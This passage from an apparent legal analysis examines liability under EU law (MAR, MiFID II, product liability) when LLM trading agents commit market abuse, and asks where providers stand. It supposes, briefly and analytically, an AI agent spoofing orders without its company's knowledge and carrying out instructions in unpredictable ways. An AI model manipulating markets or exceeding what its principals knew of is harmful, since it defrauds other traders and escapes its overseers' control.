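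The complaint about deterrence is partly right. Suppose a scheme earns a company €2 million and has a 20% chance of discovery. A fine of three times the profit has an expected cost of €1.2 million, so the scheme is still profitable. A €15 million fine has an expected cost of €3 million and would deter it. But this calculation assumes that the company chooses to cheat. If it does not know its agent is spoofing, it can respond to the threat of a fine only by testing and monitoring the agent better.

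In *AI and market abuse*, a research paper published by the Italian regulator Consob, Consulich, Maugeri and colleagues (2023) distinguish "weak" AI, which depends on preset instructions, from "strong" AI, which learns and acts unpredictably. They think existing rules can be extended to cover weak AI, but that strong AI needs new criteria for attributing responsibility. They identify three possible solutions and find problems with each. An LLM agent does not fit neatly into either category, because it follows a person's instructions but may carry them out in ways that person could not predict. An authority trying to establish liability can at least start with those instructions.

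### The position of model providers

MAR's recitals extend the prohibitions to people who develop software "in collaboration with a trader" to facilitate market abuse. That would cover a programmer who builds a spoofing agent at a trader's request. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers does not normally collaborate with any of them, even if it could have foreseen some misuse. Continuing to serve a customer after repeated reports of abuse would look worse, but ignoring those reports would still fall short of collaboration.

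Customers will find it hard to recover trading losses from the provider. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Customers therefore have to rely on national law and their contract with the provider, which usually limits the provider's liability.

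A provider whose agent chooses investments for a customer under a mandate may be carrying out portfolio management, which requires authorisation under MiFID II. If so, it would owe the duties of an investment firm, including the duty to report suspicious orders. It is uncertain whether the same applies to the provider of a general chatbot connected to a broker, because the customer supplies the goal and the provider may not know that the model is trading.
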